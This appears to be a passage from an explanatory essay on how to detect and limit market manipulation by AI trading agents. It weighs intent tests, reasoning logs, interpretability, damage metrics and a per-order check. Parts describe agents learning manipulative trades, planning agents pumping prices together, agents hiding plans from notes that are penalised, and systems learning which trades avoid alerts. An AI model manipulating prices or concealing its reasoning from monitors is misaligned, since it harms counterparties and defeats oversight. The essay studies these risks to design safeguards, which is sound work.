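If the close were going to rise anyway, the trader in B would save $5,000 by not trading, so the trader intended the rise. The fund would still buy, so it did not intend the rise. It intended to obtain the shares, since it would have stayed out of the market if someone had guaranteed it the shares on the same terms.

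The test also works for a fund with both motives. The fund in the previous section needed 10,000 shares but bought 15,000 to increase the payout on a contract. If the higher close were guaranteed, it would buy only 10,000, so it intended the rise. The but-for test from Phillips's trial gives the same result.

Sometimes holding one outcome fixed isn't enough. Suppose the trader in B has a second contract, tied to the day's average price, that gains $8,000 from the same purchases. If only the higher close were assured, the trader would still buy, spending $5,000 to gain $8,000 on the second contract. If only the higher average were assured, the trader would still buy to gain on the first. Testing each outcome alone would therefore suggest that the trader intended neither rise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, held fixed together, removes the reason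 to act. Here that set contains both prices, so the trader intended both rises.

In Trade A, the trader buys 1,000 shares at an average of $55 on the exchanges and sells them elsewhere at $57. Whether the trader intended the price rise depends on the alternative used for comparison. Compared with doing nothing, the trader did not intend the rise, because even if the outside price were sure to reach $57, the trader would still need to buy shares in order to sell them. But suppose the trader could have bought the shares slowly at an average of $54, in which case the outside price would have reached only $54.50. Slow buying would have earned $500, against $2,000 for fast buying. If the outside price were sure to reach $57 either way, slow buying would earn $3,000, so the trader would switch to it. On this comparison, the trader did intend the rise. Someone who bought fast for another reason,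 with no plan to sell elsewhere, would not switch.

The verdict on A therefore depends on which alternatives the tester considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that choice open and accept that people may disagree about it. This problem arises in every round trip, including the one Mizuta's program learned, because a trader with no outside position must own the shares to profit from a rise. The test works best when the agent has an outside position.

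Trade C shows that the tester should fix only the final price, not every price along the way. The buyer has found that a $50 share is worth $60 and pushes the price to $56. If the price were going to end at $56 anyway, the buyer would still want the shares, so the buyer did not intend the rise. If the tester instead fixed every price along the way, the buyer's orders would no longer move the price, and the buyer could get all the shares at $50. That would be better for the buyer than the original plan, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the buyer intended the rise.

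### Do foreseen side effects count?

In all these versions, an agent does not intend its side effects. Ashton thinks this is wrong for criminal law, and gives the example of someone who bombs an aeroplane to collect the insurance. The bomber would plant the bomb even if the passengers were sure to survive, so under the assured-outcome test he did not intend their deaths. English law can treat a nearly certain side effect as intended, and lawyers call this oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), also by Ashton, adds this idea to the formal definitions.

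Ashton's definition of direct intent is broad as well. It has four conditions:

1. The agent could have acted differently.
2. It could observe or infer the result.
3. It could foresee that its action would cause the result.
4. It wanted the result, or some other action would foreseeably have been less likely to cause it.

The fund in D meets all four conditions, because buying fewer shares would have been less likely to raise the close. The buyer in C meets them too. Ashton defends the second half of the last condition as a description of what courts do when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking. That rule is reasonable when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but in a market it would forbid any large order whose effect on the price was foreseeable. The jury instructions in Phillips's case distinguished foresight from purpose, so American manipulation law is closer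 to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account.

Ashton's worry still applies to agents, since a program that pursues a single goal may cause a lot of damage as a side effect. A developer who wants to prevent that damage needs a rule about effects. Intent was used to separate B from D, and it could no longer do that if it covered every foreseen effect.

### Running the test on an actual agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues offer a version based on behaviour. The tester fixes an outcome in the agent's environment so that it happens whatever the agent does. If the agent then changes its behaviour, it intended the outcome.

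Changing an agent's environment can show that the agent is not pursuing its reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin, although someone reading the reward function would have assumed it did. Another agent, trained with the coin in varied places, went to the coin wherever it was.

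A tester could examine Shearer and Rauterberg's agent by fixing the benchmark in the simulator so that the agent's orders no longer moved it. If the agent then stopped trading at a loss, it had intended to move the benchmark. But an agent that has finished training may be unable to detect the change. It might keep making the losing trades it learned in training, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had no such intent. To avoid this error, the tester could train a second copy in a market where the benchmark is fixed. If that copy never learns the losing trades, the first copy learned them because they moved the benchmark.

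A tester can tell a language model that an outcome is assured and see whether its answer changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

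The test worked less well in another of Ward and colleagues' examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Similarly, a trading agent told that the closing price will rise whatever it does might stop buying because the statement reminded it of manipulation. It would then fail the test even if it had not intended to manipulate the price.

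The assured-outcome test also has the same loophole as the but-for test. An agent that already has to buy at the close could acquire the contract first. If the price rise were assured, the agent would still make the purchases and would have even more reason to acquire the contract, so the test finds no intent in either step.

### What the agent writes

Koch and Phillips revealed their intent in emails and messages. Language models often leave a similar record because they write out their reasoning before they act. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), each model trades one asset repeatedly with the sole goal of maximising its total profit. With every order, it may write up to sixty words of notes to itself for the next period. The prompt does not mention manipulation. If a model came up with a plan to push the price, its notes would be an obvious place to look for it.

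Written reasoning can reveal the steps of a plan as well as its goal. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and then tried to. A trading agent might write that it should raise the closing price before a contract settles. A tester could then check the statement by holding the closing price fixed, regardless of the agent's trades, and seeing whether the agent still makes them.

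However, this evidence becomes less reliable once a developer uses it to penalise the agent. Suppose the developer lowers the agent's reward whenever its notes mention pushing up the close. The agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the trade or by not writing down the plan. Giving up trade B costs $25,000 and omitting the plan costs nothing, so training would favour an agent that makes the trade and leaves the plan out of its notes.

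Training should therefore not reward or penalize the agent for its written reasoning. Even then, a lack of incriminating notes is only weak evidence that the agent did not intend to manipulate the market, and agents that only output orders, like Tsaknaki and colleagues' learning agent, write no notes.

### What happens inside the agent

Ashton argues that one can look inside a program to see what it intended, and contrasts this with an English judge's remark to a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to find out. Carroll and colleagues cite some encouraging examples, including agents trained to play capture-the-flag. Researchers found patterns of activity in these agents that corresponded to important facts about the game, such as the status of the flag. If a trading agent had a similar pattern for "the close will rise because of my order", a tester could check whether that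 pattern was active when the agent decided to buy.

Some agents may have no internal representation of intent to find. Q-learning agents like those of Dou, Goldstein and Ji store values in a table, which might give a high value to buying just before the close without containing any prediction of the closing price. Larger networks may contain such predictions, but Carroll and colleagues warn that the networks' internal concepts may not match human ones. For example, a network might have learned a concept that combines the time of day, its own holdings and the payout, with no separate part that means "raise the price".

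The evidence on language models is mixed too. Carroll and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to keep track of the board, but in 2023 they described work on measuring language models' intent as preliminary. If a measurement suggested that an agent intended to move a price, that would be a good reason to run the assured-outcome test but weak grounds for punishing anyone. Finding no sign of such intent would also be a weak reason to let the agent trade unsupervised.

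### Who can run these tests

A broker that connects customers' accounts to Claude or ChatGPT can test how the model behaves, but only the company that runs the model can examine its internal activity.

| Test | What the tester needs | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reward function | the formula, and every contract whose value counts towards the reward | finds nothing suspicious in a plain profit reward |
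| Assured outcome, from beliefs and values (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | the agent's expectations, its values and a list of alternative actions | the verdict changes with the alternatives considered |
| Assured outcome, from behaviour (Ward and colleagues) | a simulator or prompt in which to fix the outcome, and an agent that notices the change | clears agents that act from habit; may misjudge those that react to the wording |
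| Written reasoning | the full record, and assurance that nobody trained the agent to hide its reasons | misses what the agent doesn't write |
| Internal activity | access to the model's internals, and tools for interpreting them | finds no clear concept, or misreads one |

These tests all examine the agent, so they can't detect a customer who asks only for shares at the close and doesn't mention a contract at another firm. The agent will rightly pass. To catch the customer, a broker has to find out about the contract some other way.

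According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, but British rules do not require intent. A British regulator can therefore act against manipulation by an agent without first establishing what the agent intended.

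## What does a ban based on effects forbid, and can the effects be measured?

An effects-based ban forbids trades that damage the market, whatever the trader's reasons. This would suit AI trading agents because it avoids the question of what a program intended, but it would require a definition of damage and a way to measure it.

### Why harm might be a better test than intent

Soon after the CFTC lost its case against DRW, the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* that the regulators' theory failed because it equated a bad motive with harm. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, summarises three of her objections to relying on intent. The first is that intent is hard to prove. The second is that a ban on bad intent also covers failed attempts, and pursuing those uses up resources without protecting anyone. The third is that the law should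 leave alone any strategy that is sure to lose money.

The second objection would have helped Donald Koch, who tried and failed to raise the closing price of Cheviot Financial. The third objection is weak when a trader has an outside position, because the trader can lose money on the trades and still profit overall.

Fletcher's example of a well-decided case is the one against Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that built up large holdings of natural gas futures in February and April 2006. Each time, it flooded the market with offers to sell in the last minutes of the final trading day, once selling 99 percent of its holdings in four minutes. The fund also held gas swaps that gained from a low closing price. The CFTC had text messages showing what the trader Brian Hunter wanted, but it also examined the damage. In Fletcher's view, the trades were wrong because they hurt the market and the fund's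 counterparties, not because of what Hunter was thinking. But the court had the messages too, so the case doesn't show that proof of harm would have been enough without them.

Fletcher looks for two kinds of harm. One is harm to efficiency, or interference with the market's ability to find an accurate price. Dominance by one trader, volatile prices, and illiquidity each raise suspicion of this harm. Fletcher treats them as grounds for further investigation, not proof, which is sensible because they also occur innocently. For example, Koch's firm was the only buyer of High Country Bancorp shares on September 30, but an innocent trader buying in its place would also have been the only buyer.

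The other is harm to integrity, or unfairness, which Fletcher defines as "unjust wealth transfers". A trader is unfair if their trades create conditions that improperly reduce the other side's chances. A developer can't compute "unjust" or "improperly". Fox and colleagues criticize other definitions for condemning conduct without explaining what breaks the rule, and this part of Fletcher's proposal has the same problem.

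In that article Fletcher still wanted proof of both intent and harm. *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021) would drop the scienter requirement for trading programs and look at the result instead. Defence lawyers also stress harm, but to narrow the ban. Millar and Pantano, in the Futures and Derivatives Law Report (2019), accept that flooding the market at the close can be manipulative, but only because it controls the price or makes it artificial.

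### Which damage counts

*How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2008) defines the damage more exactly, as a loss of both price accuracy and liquidity. Its definition of manipulation also requires the trader to intend a scheme that causes both losses, so a developer who wants a ban based purely on effects has to leave out the intent requirement.

Kyle and Viswanathan require damage to both price accuracy and liquidity because honest trading usually harms one of them. They call a strategy "unambiguously bad" only if it harms both. Informed trading makes prices more accurate but reduces liquidity. Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) explain, in slides with the same title, that trading to hedge a risk may add noise to prices but makes the market deeper, because liquidity suppliers can safely trade with hedgers. A rule against any loss of accuracy would therefore catch hedgers,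 and a rule against any loss of liquidity would catch people who trade on their research.

This test permits some trading that others condemn. Kyle and Viswanathan call it benign to push a price until it sets off other people's stop-loss orders, because this may even out liquidity across price levels. They also defend an informed buyer who sometimes sells as a bluff, like the insider in Chakraborty and Yılmaz's model. The bluffing may add a little liquidity, and the extra profit encourages people to do research.

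Insider trading illustrates Fox and colleagues' objection that a strategy might badly harm liquidity while slightly improving accuracy. It makes prices more accurate, but they conclude that the gain does not justify the loss of liquidity. This test would not prohibit insider trading, though other laws do. Trading on one's own research also makes prices more accurate and reduces liquidity, but Fox and colleagues think it is worthwhile on balance.

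The objection is right, but a developer who accepts it and wants to allow research while forbidding insider trading has to decide how much liquidity a given amount of accuracy is worth. A ban that covers only trading that worsens both accuracy and liquidity avoids that comparison.

### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation first by its effects. It remains in force with amendments, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. As adopted, Article 12 covers any trade or order that "gives, or is likely to give" false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures or is likely to secure an abnormal or artificial price. This clause doesn't mention intent, but the clause on spreading false information applies only to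 people who knew or ought to have known that it was false.

The words "is likely to" allow a regulator to act against a failed attempt. They also make it possible to judge an order before it has any effect, which a developer must do to stop an agent in time.

Article 12 then gives examples. One is trading at the opening or close in a way that misleads investors who rely on those prices. Another is algorithmic trading that creates a misleading signal, in particular by placing orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend", which is how Mizuta's program made its profit.

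A trader accused under the main clause has a defence if they can establish both that the trades had legitimate reasons and that they conformed to an accepted practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally recognised under Article 13, *Accepted market practices*. In the United States, by contrast, prosecutors have to prove that the trader had a bad purpose.

Trades B and D are identical purchases that raise a closing price by $0.30. If that price is artificial, the trader in B has no legitimate reason for the purchases, because their only purpose was the payout on a contract. The fund in D has one, since it needed the shares, but it would also have to show that buying this way is an accepted practice. It might do better to argue that its order misled nobody because it really wanted the shares. Both defences depend on why the fund bought the shares, so the regulation still relies on purpose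 to distinguish D from B.

### Turning damage into numbers

A developer who wants to limit an agent's damage needs a formula for it. For price accuracy, one measure is the average squared gap between the price and the asset's underlying value:

price error = average of (price − value)²

Squaring the gap between price and value makes errors in both directions count and gives large ones more weight. In trade C, the researcher buys a $50 share that is worth $60 and pushes the price to $56, so the squared gap falls from 100 to 16.

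If a trade moves the price by *d*, the squared gap changes by

(price + *d* − value)² − (price − value)² = *d*² + 2*d* × (price − value)

The first term is always positive. The second is negative when the trade moves the price towards the value, and in trade C it outweighs the first, giving 36 − 120 = −84. A trader who knows nothing about the value is as likely to push the price the wrong way as the right way, so the second term averages zero and the expected damage is *d*², or 0.09 for a push of $0.30.

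Such a trader can still improve a price by luck. If the shares in trade B were $0.20 too cheap, the push would leave them $0.10 too expensive, and the squared gap would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. But Yadlin's argument that some manipulators make prices more accurate requires traders who know whether the price is too high or too low.

For liquidity, a simple measure is price impact per unit traded:

*λ* = change in price ÷ net number of shares bought

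A higher *λ* means a less liquid market. If buying an extra 1,000 shares raises the quotes by ten cents, *λ* is $0.10 per thousand shares. Kyle and Obizhaeva derive a broader empirical measure that also reflects trading costs and capital requirements.

A trade can move the price a lot without damaging liquidity. An agent that buys 3,000 shares in this market raises the price by $0.30, but *λ* is still $0.10 per thousand shares. Liquidity falls only if suppliers later charge more, say $0.12 per thousand, because they have learned that they lose money to traders like this one. That damage comes from a strategy that one agent uses repeatedly, or that many copies of the agent use, and nobody can detect it in a single trade.

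### A limit on damage

The developer can now write the ban as a constraint on training:

maximise expected profit, provided that
expected increase in price error ≤ *e* and
expected increase in *λ* ≤ *l*

This version forbids too much of either kind of damage. Under Kyle and Viswanathan's version, the agent breaks the rule only if it exceeds both limits. To meet Fox and colleagues' objection, the developer could use one limit on a weighted sum:

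*a* × (increase in price error) + *b* × (increase in *λ*) ≤ limit

The weights *a* and *b* set how much added accuracy makes up for a given loss of liquidity. Price error is in squared dollars and *λ* is in dollars per share, so the units give no basis for choosing the weights.

A limit has a clear advantage over a penalty that the developer subtracts from profit, because the limit stays the same however much the agent could earn by breaking it. A penalty of $20,000 would not stop trade B, which earns $25,000, and no fixed penalty would stop a trader with a big enough contract.

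But a limit on average damage lets an agent do a lot of damage on one day if it does little on the others. Suppose the average increase in squared error at the close may not exceed 0.01 over a quarter, which allows a push of ten cents every day. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the daily increases may total 0.63. An agent that leaves the price alone for 62 days can then push it by about $0.79, the square root of 0.63, on the last one. A manipulator would probably choose that day, since the study of closing prices that Fox and colleagues cite found manipulation more likely at the ends of months and quarters. The developer should therefore apply the limit to each closing price separately.

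Averaging over the day causes a similar problem. If the push in trade B lasts five minutes of a 390-minute trading day, it adds only about 0.001 to the day's average squared error, but a contract that settles at the close is still off by the full $0.30. The measure has to give extra weight to the moments when contracts settle.

### Estimating the true value

In a simulated market, a tester can calculate price error exactly. The market in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) has 25 traders with their own reasons to trade, one market maker, and an underlying value that moves randomly around a long-run average. At the end, every share turns into cash at the final underlying value, so no trade can change what a share is worth.

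Nobody can look up the value of a real share, so the developer needs a substitute. The price just before the trade is the easiest to obtain, but using it counts every price move as damage, so Trade C would score 36 instead of −84.

Trade C would count as making the price more accurate if it were judged against a later price, once the market reached $60. But later prices also reflect later news, and sometimes the trade itself has changed the value. Kyle and Viswanathan describe a 2006 model by Goldstein and Guembel in which a trader sells large numbers of borrowed shares in a good company that needs to raise money. The price falls so low that managers and investors take it as bad news and withhold the financing. The company fails, the shares become worthless and the trader profits. The trader's selling makes the price more accurate when it is measured against the final value of zero.

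Later prices can also mislead in a squeeze. Kyle and Viswanathan point out that prices may correctly forecast a coming squeeze while still sending goods to the wrong place. They distinguish accuracy, meaning whether prices give good signals, from market efficiency, meaning whether anyone could have predicted the next price. Comparing a price with later prices mostly tests market efficiency.

The developer could also use the agent's own estimate of value. But if a higher estimate lowers the damage score for buying, training will favour agents that estimate high. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, describes a related danger in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), in a deliberately pessimistic scenario where self-learning systems work out which behaviour triggers alerts and which trades are easiest to justify. The estimate should therefore come from a source the agent can't influence.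 Even then it may be wrong, as it was when the CFTC and DRW disagreed about the value of a swap contract and the judge sided with DRW.

### The missing comparison market

The damage a trade does is the difference between the market with the trade and the market without it, but in a real market only the first can be observed. In a simulator, a tester can run the same day twice with the same random numbers, leaving out the agent's orders the second time. Any difference between the two runs is then due to the agent.

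On a real exchange, someone has to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. Suppose a good statistical model typically misses the closing price by about $1. Nobody could detect a push of $0.30 on a single day. Averaging over n similar days reduces the noise to $1/√n, so it would take about 45 closes before the push was twice the size of the noise. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues would like courts to rely much more on statistics to detect manipulation and to dismiss weak cases early. That is reasonable when a trader does the same thing for months, but it won't help much if the trader does it only once.

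A firm that runs its own agent can measure the agent's effect better by experimenting. It could cancel the agent's closing orders on randomly chosen days and compare closing prices on those days with prices on the other days. It would need enough days for a reliable comparison and would have to accept the cost of the missed trades.

Neither the experiment nor the simulator's second run measures the damage to liquidity. Fox and colleagues compare a world where a practice is common with a world where something prevents it, after everyone has adapted to each. If a tester removes one day's orders but leaves everyone else's habits unchanged, *λ* hardly changes. To measure the long-run damage, the tester would have to let simulated suppliers learn from the beginning in a market without the agent. The result would then depend on how closely those suppliers resembled real ones.

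The tester also has to decide what the agent would have done instead. If the fund in D would have bought nothing, its order caused the whole $0.30 rise. If it would have bought the same shares gradually during the day, part of that rise would have happened anyway. The assured-outcome test for intent depended on a similar choice.

### When to measure

Whether trading looks harmful can depend on when its effect on the price is measured. Amaranth's selling distorted the price for minutes, so a measurement taken the next morning might find no distortion. Chakraborty and Yılmaz's insider at first trades against good information, which makes the price less accurate for a while. An early measurement would show only this harm, although the insider's later trades may bring the price closer to the true value.

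The agent will adapt to whatever horizon the developer chooses for measuring damage. If damage counts only until the end of the day, a strategy that distorts the next day's opening price will score as harmless. Measuring at several horizons would help, but each needs its own limit and estimate of value.

### Dividing the damage among several agents

Suppose a share is correctly priced until two agents each push its closing price up by $0.30. Either push alone would create a squared error of 0.09. Together they move the price by $0.60 and create a squared error of 0.36, twice the sum of the separate errors.

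There are several ways to divide the total damage of 0.36 between the two agents. Assigning each agent the damage it would have done alone gives 0.09 each and leaves half the total unassigned. Assigning each the damage that would disappear if it stayed out gives 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 each, which adds up to more than the total. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a jointly produced total, averages the damage each agent adds over the orders in which they could have arrived. The first to arrive would add 0.09 and the second 0.27, so each is responsible for 0.18.

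The problem grows with the number of agents. An agent that pushes the price up by one cent on its own causes an error of 0.0001, which any sensible limit would allow. If a hundred agents each do this, they move the price by $1 and cause an error of 1, or 0.01 each. An agent can't work out its share without knowing what the others are doing.

This matters for brokers whose customers all use agents built on the same few models. The AFM warns that such models can amplify one another and produce outcomes that no single participant can foresee or control, even if each firm follows sound practices. A broker could apply one limit to all the agents on its platform, but it wouldn't see agents on other platforms. It also couldn't tell from the limit whether the agents were pumping the price together, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning agents did, or had all responded to the same news.

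### The four test trades

The table shows the likely effects of each test trade if traders made it regularly, assuming the trader in A knows nothing about the shares' value.

| Trade | Price error | Liquidity | Forbidden if both get worse | Forbidden if either gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, buying on exchanges and selling elsewhere | rises on average | worse, because whoever buys at the high price loses and becomes more cautious | forbidden | forbidden |
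| B, pushing up the close for a contract | rises at the close | little changed | allowed | forbidden |
| C, buying on good research | falls | worse, because suppliers lose to informed buyers | allowed | forbidden |
| D, buying at the close because the fund needs shares | rises at the close | little changed | allowed | forbidden |

A ban based on Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, without its intent requirement, would forbid only trades that harm both price accuracy and liquidity. It would allow trade B, the most plainly profitable kind of manipulation, because B makes prices less accurate but gives liquidity suppliers no reason to widen their quotes. A ban on trades that do either kind of harm would forbid B, but it would also forbid trading on good research.

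With suitable weights, the limit on the sum could forbid A and B and allow C. But no weights can separate B from D, because both trades produce the same prices and response from suppliers. Any formula that uses only those quantities gives them the same score. Kyle and Viswanathan saw this difficulty themselves. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes their remark that a legal scheme and an illegal one might differ only in "private information in the mind of the perpetrator".

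Kyle and Viswanathan also describe an honest trade that looks even more like trade B. Suppose a trader holds the contract from trade B, which pays $100,000 for each dollar of the closing price, and wants to keep the same exposure after it expires. The trader replaces it by buying 100,000 shares at the closing price. Each extra cent on the close adds $1,000 to the payout and $1,000 to the cost of the shares, so the trader gains nothing from a higher price. Kyle and Viswanathan call this benign and criticise European regulators for seeming to dislike it. Under an effects-based ban, the price rise from the purchase would still count against the trader.

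Treating B and D alike is a serious fault in a law that punishes people. The fund has deceived nobody, and if it can't finish its purchases at the close, it breaks its promise to investors.

But one argument for treating them alike is that everyone who settles a contract at that closing price gets the wrong amount, whichever of the two did the buying. Fox and colleagues call manipulation an "informational pollutant", and a limit on pollution usually applies whatever the polluter's reasons. The fund could spread its purchases over the day and do less damage, but without a rule it has little reason to consider other people's contracts.

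The damage is the same on a single day but differs over many days. Funds sell as well as buy, so they raise some closing prices and lower others, and a person with a contract tied to the close gains about as often as they lose. The trader in B always pushes the price against whoever holds the other side of the contract, so that person loses every time. Price error doesn't capture this difference because squaring removes the direction of the push. Measuring it requires knowing who holds the contract.

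The fault is easier to accept when a developer is limiting its own agent. Buying more slowly may cost the user money, but nobody goes to prison. The AFM says firms remain fully accountable for what their self-learning systems do, and that market integrity depends on the objectives and constraints people give those systems.

The developer could also avoid estimating the share's value by capping the agent's own price impact. If an uninformed push of *d* does expected damage of *d*², a cap of $0.10 at the close limits the expected damage to 0.01, a ninth of that in trade B. An informed buyer like the one in C would have to buy more gradually. But the cap doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. If price impact is proportional to trade size, the cost of a push grows with its square, so a push of $0.10 would cost about $560 instead of $5,000. The contract would still gain $10,000, and a trader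 who tripled the contract's size would gain $30,000 again.

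## Can a trade be judged by whether it makes sense on its own?

A cap on price impact leaves the incentive in trade B intact, because the incentive comes from the contract. A stand-alone test checks whether a trade would be worth making without the trader's outside position. Trade B fails this test, because without the contract nobody would lose $5,000 to raise a closing price by thirty cents. The fund in trade D needs the shares, so it would place the same orders with or without a contract.

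### Trigger, nexus and target

In 2012 Shaun Ledgerwood and Paul Carpenter of the consulting firm Brattle built a general account of manipulation around this idea in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*. They divide a scheme into three parts. The trigger is a trade that loses money and moves a price, the nexus is that price, and the target is an outside position whose value depends on it. In trade B, these are the share purchases, the closing price and the contract.

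Their main example is a housing market. Two-bedroom condominiums in one area sell for about $500,000, and everyone relies on a website that publishes the average price of the past 30 days' sales. The average covers 19 sales when an owner sells a twentieth condo for $100,000. It falls to

(19 × $500,000 + $100,000) ÷ 20 = $480,000

The owner then buys 50 condos at the published average, saving $20,000 on each, or $1 million in total. The owner gave up $400,000 on the sale, leaving a net gain of $600,000.

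This owner started with one condo and had no power over the market in the usual sense. Anyone who asked $700,000 would lose the buyer to a cheaper seller. But nobody competes to sell at $100,000, so a small trader who is willing to lose money can still move a benchmark. Ledgerwood and Carpenter admit that the plan could fail. Other people might ignore such an odd sale, or sellers might raise their prices once somebody started buying fifty condos. The average has to fall by more than $8,000 per condo for the owner to come out ahead. In general, a scheme of this kind pays if

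gain per unit × size of target > loss per unit × size of trigger

The framework draws on both intent and effect. A loss the trader knowingly accepted is evidence of intent, since people rarely lose money on purpose without a reason. The size of the target shows that the trader could profit from the loss, and the nexus shows how the loss produced that profit. The price change multiplied by the size of the target measures the trader's gain, and a court that needs proof of an artificial price can look at that change.

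Ledgerwood and Carpenter also think the losing trade is deceptive in itself. Other traders assume that a buyer never bids more than the asset is worth to that buyer, and a manipulator exploits that assumption. This is close to Thel's argument, and Millar and Pantano would reject it too. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2019, when *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act*, by Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues, classed deliberately uneconomic trading as "transactional fraud" but said that American rules had produced no consensus definition of manipulation.

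At least one court has accepted this kind of evidence. The CFTC's only win under its old artificial-price standard was against Anthony DiPlacido, a broker who traded electricity futures in 1998 for a client whose other contracts were tied to the settlement price. The court that upheld the ruling noted that he "intentionally paid more than he would have had to pay" to raise the closing quotation.

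### A loss compared with what?

Suppose the owner had bought the condo decades ago for $60,000. The owner would record an accounting profit of $40,000 on the sale, despite having turned down $400,000. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore measure losses against opportunity cost, the best alternative the trader gave up.

The choice matters even more when a trader has two motives. Suppose the fund that needs 10,000 shares at the close would lose $50,000 by breaking its promise to buy them. It also holds the contract from trade B, which pays $100,000 for each dollar of the closing price. Suppose too that every 1,000 shares it buys raises the close by two cents, and that the price falls back the next day.

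| | Buys 10,000 shares | Buys 15,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the closing price | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Overpayment on the shares | $1,000 | $2,250 |
| Result without the contract, compared with buying nothing | $49,000 | $47,750 |
| Extra payout on the contract | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The larger order makes good sense on its own compared with buying nothing, so it would pass a test that measured losses against zero. But on its own it makes $1,250 less than the smaller order, and it is worthwhile only because the contract pays $10,000 more.

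### A check before each order

An agent could run the test on every order it plans to send:

1. List the outside positions whose value depends on a price the order might move.
2. Find the best order to send if none of those positions existed. That may be no order at all.
3. Estimate how much better or worse the planned order does than that one, leaving the positions out. Call the difference *S*.
4. Estimate how much more the positions gain from the planned order's effect on the price. Call this *P*.
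5. Flag the planned order if *S* is negative and *S* + *P* is positive.

For the fund's larger order, *S* is −$1,250 and *P* is $10,000, so the agent flags it. The assured-outcome test for intent gives the same answer, but it requires a tester to work out what the agent wants, while this check needs only a list of positions and some estimates.

| Trade | Best order without an outside position | *S* | *P* | Flagged? |
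|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, buying on exchanges and selling elsewhere | the same order | 0 | 0 | no |
| B, pushing up the close for a contract | no order | −$5,000 | $30,000 | yes |
| C, buying on good research | the same order | 0 | 0 | no |
| D, buying at the close because the fund needs shares | the same order | 0 | 0 | no |

The check separates B from D, which no measure of price error or liquidity could do, and it does not restrict research. Kyle and Viswanathan's honest trader, who replaces an expiring contract with shares bought at the close, also passes the check, because *S* + *P* is zero in that case.

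The test misses trade A because A has no outside position. It also misses every other round trip that makes money by itself, including the one Mizuta's program learned. One could try to catch A by splitting it in two, treating the purchases on the exchanges as the trigger and the sales elsewhere as the target. In the earlier example, buying slowly would have cost $54 a share instead of $55, and the outside price would have reached only $54.50 instead of $57. Buying fast therefore cost $1,000 more but brought in $2,500 more from the sales.

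But if a trader's own shares count as a target, then anyone who buys shares and plans to resell them has a target. The buyer in C might buy quickly because a competitor is about to publish the same research, and would then have to show that the hurry had nothing to do with the price. Judging that means examining the buyer's purpose, which the stand-alone test was supposed to avoid. It seems better to accept that the test covers only outside positions and to deal with round trips some other way.

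### Hedging

A hedge is a trade that reduces the risk of something the trader already holds, so it rarely makes sense on its own. For example, an employee might own 10,000 shares of her company that she can't sell until next year. Her agent sells futures on the same number of shares, for a fee of $500. If the share price falls, she gains about as much on the futures as she loses on the shares. If she didn't own the shares, selling the futures would be a pointless gamble.

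Step 4 counts only what the outside position gains from the order's effect on the price. Selling futures can only push the share price down, which hurts her, so *P* is zero or negative and the test doesn't flag her hedge. If Step 4 counted every benefit that comes through the outside position, the test would wrongly flag the hedge, because its whole benefit comes that way.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter use size instead. In their model, each unit of the trigger loses at least as much as each unit of the target gains, so a manipulator needs a target larger than the trigger to profit. They conclude that any smaller position must be a hedge. But this test can mistake a manipulator for a hedger if the trader buys as the price rises. A trader might buy 1,000 shares at an average of $10.50, pushing the price from $10 to $11, and lose $500 when the price soon returns to $10. A contract on 800 shares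 gains $800 from the $1 rise, so the trader makes $300 overall with a target smaller than the trigger.

### Leaving outside positions out of the reward

A developer could go further and exclude outside positions from the agent's reward. The reward function at the start counted cash, shares and "value of other contracts". Deleting the last term would remove the reason Shearer and Rauterberg's agent had for trading at a loss. This change requires no flags and no estimates of *S* and *P*, and an agent that never learns what a contract is worth has nothing to gain from hiding its plans.

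The drawback is that the agent can no longer hedge. If the reward ignores the employee's shares, selling futures costs $500 and adds risk, so the agent learns not to do it. Such an agent is close to useless to a customer who uses derivatives mainly for protection.

A developer could get most of the benefit by keeping the contracts in the reward but valuing them at a price that the agent's orders cannot move. In a simulator, this would be the price from a second run of the same day without those orders. The employee's shares would still fall in bad times, so the agent would still gain from hedging them, but it would gain nothing from pushing the price. On a real exchange, the developer would have to estimate that price.

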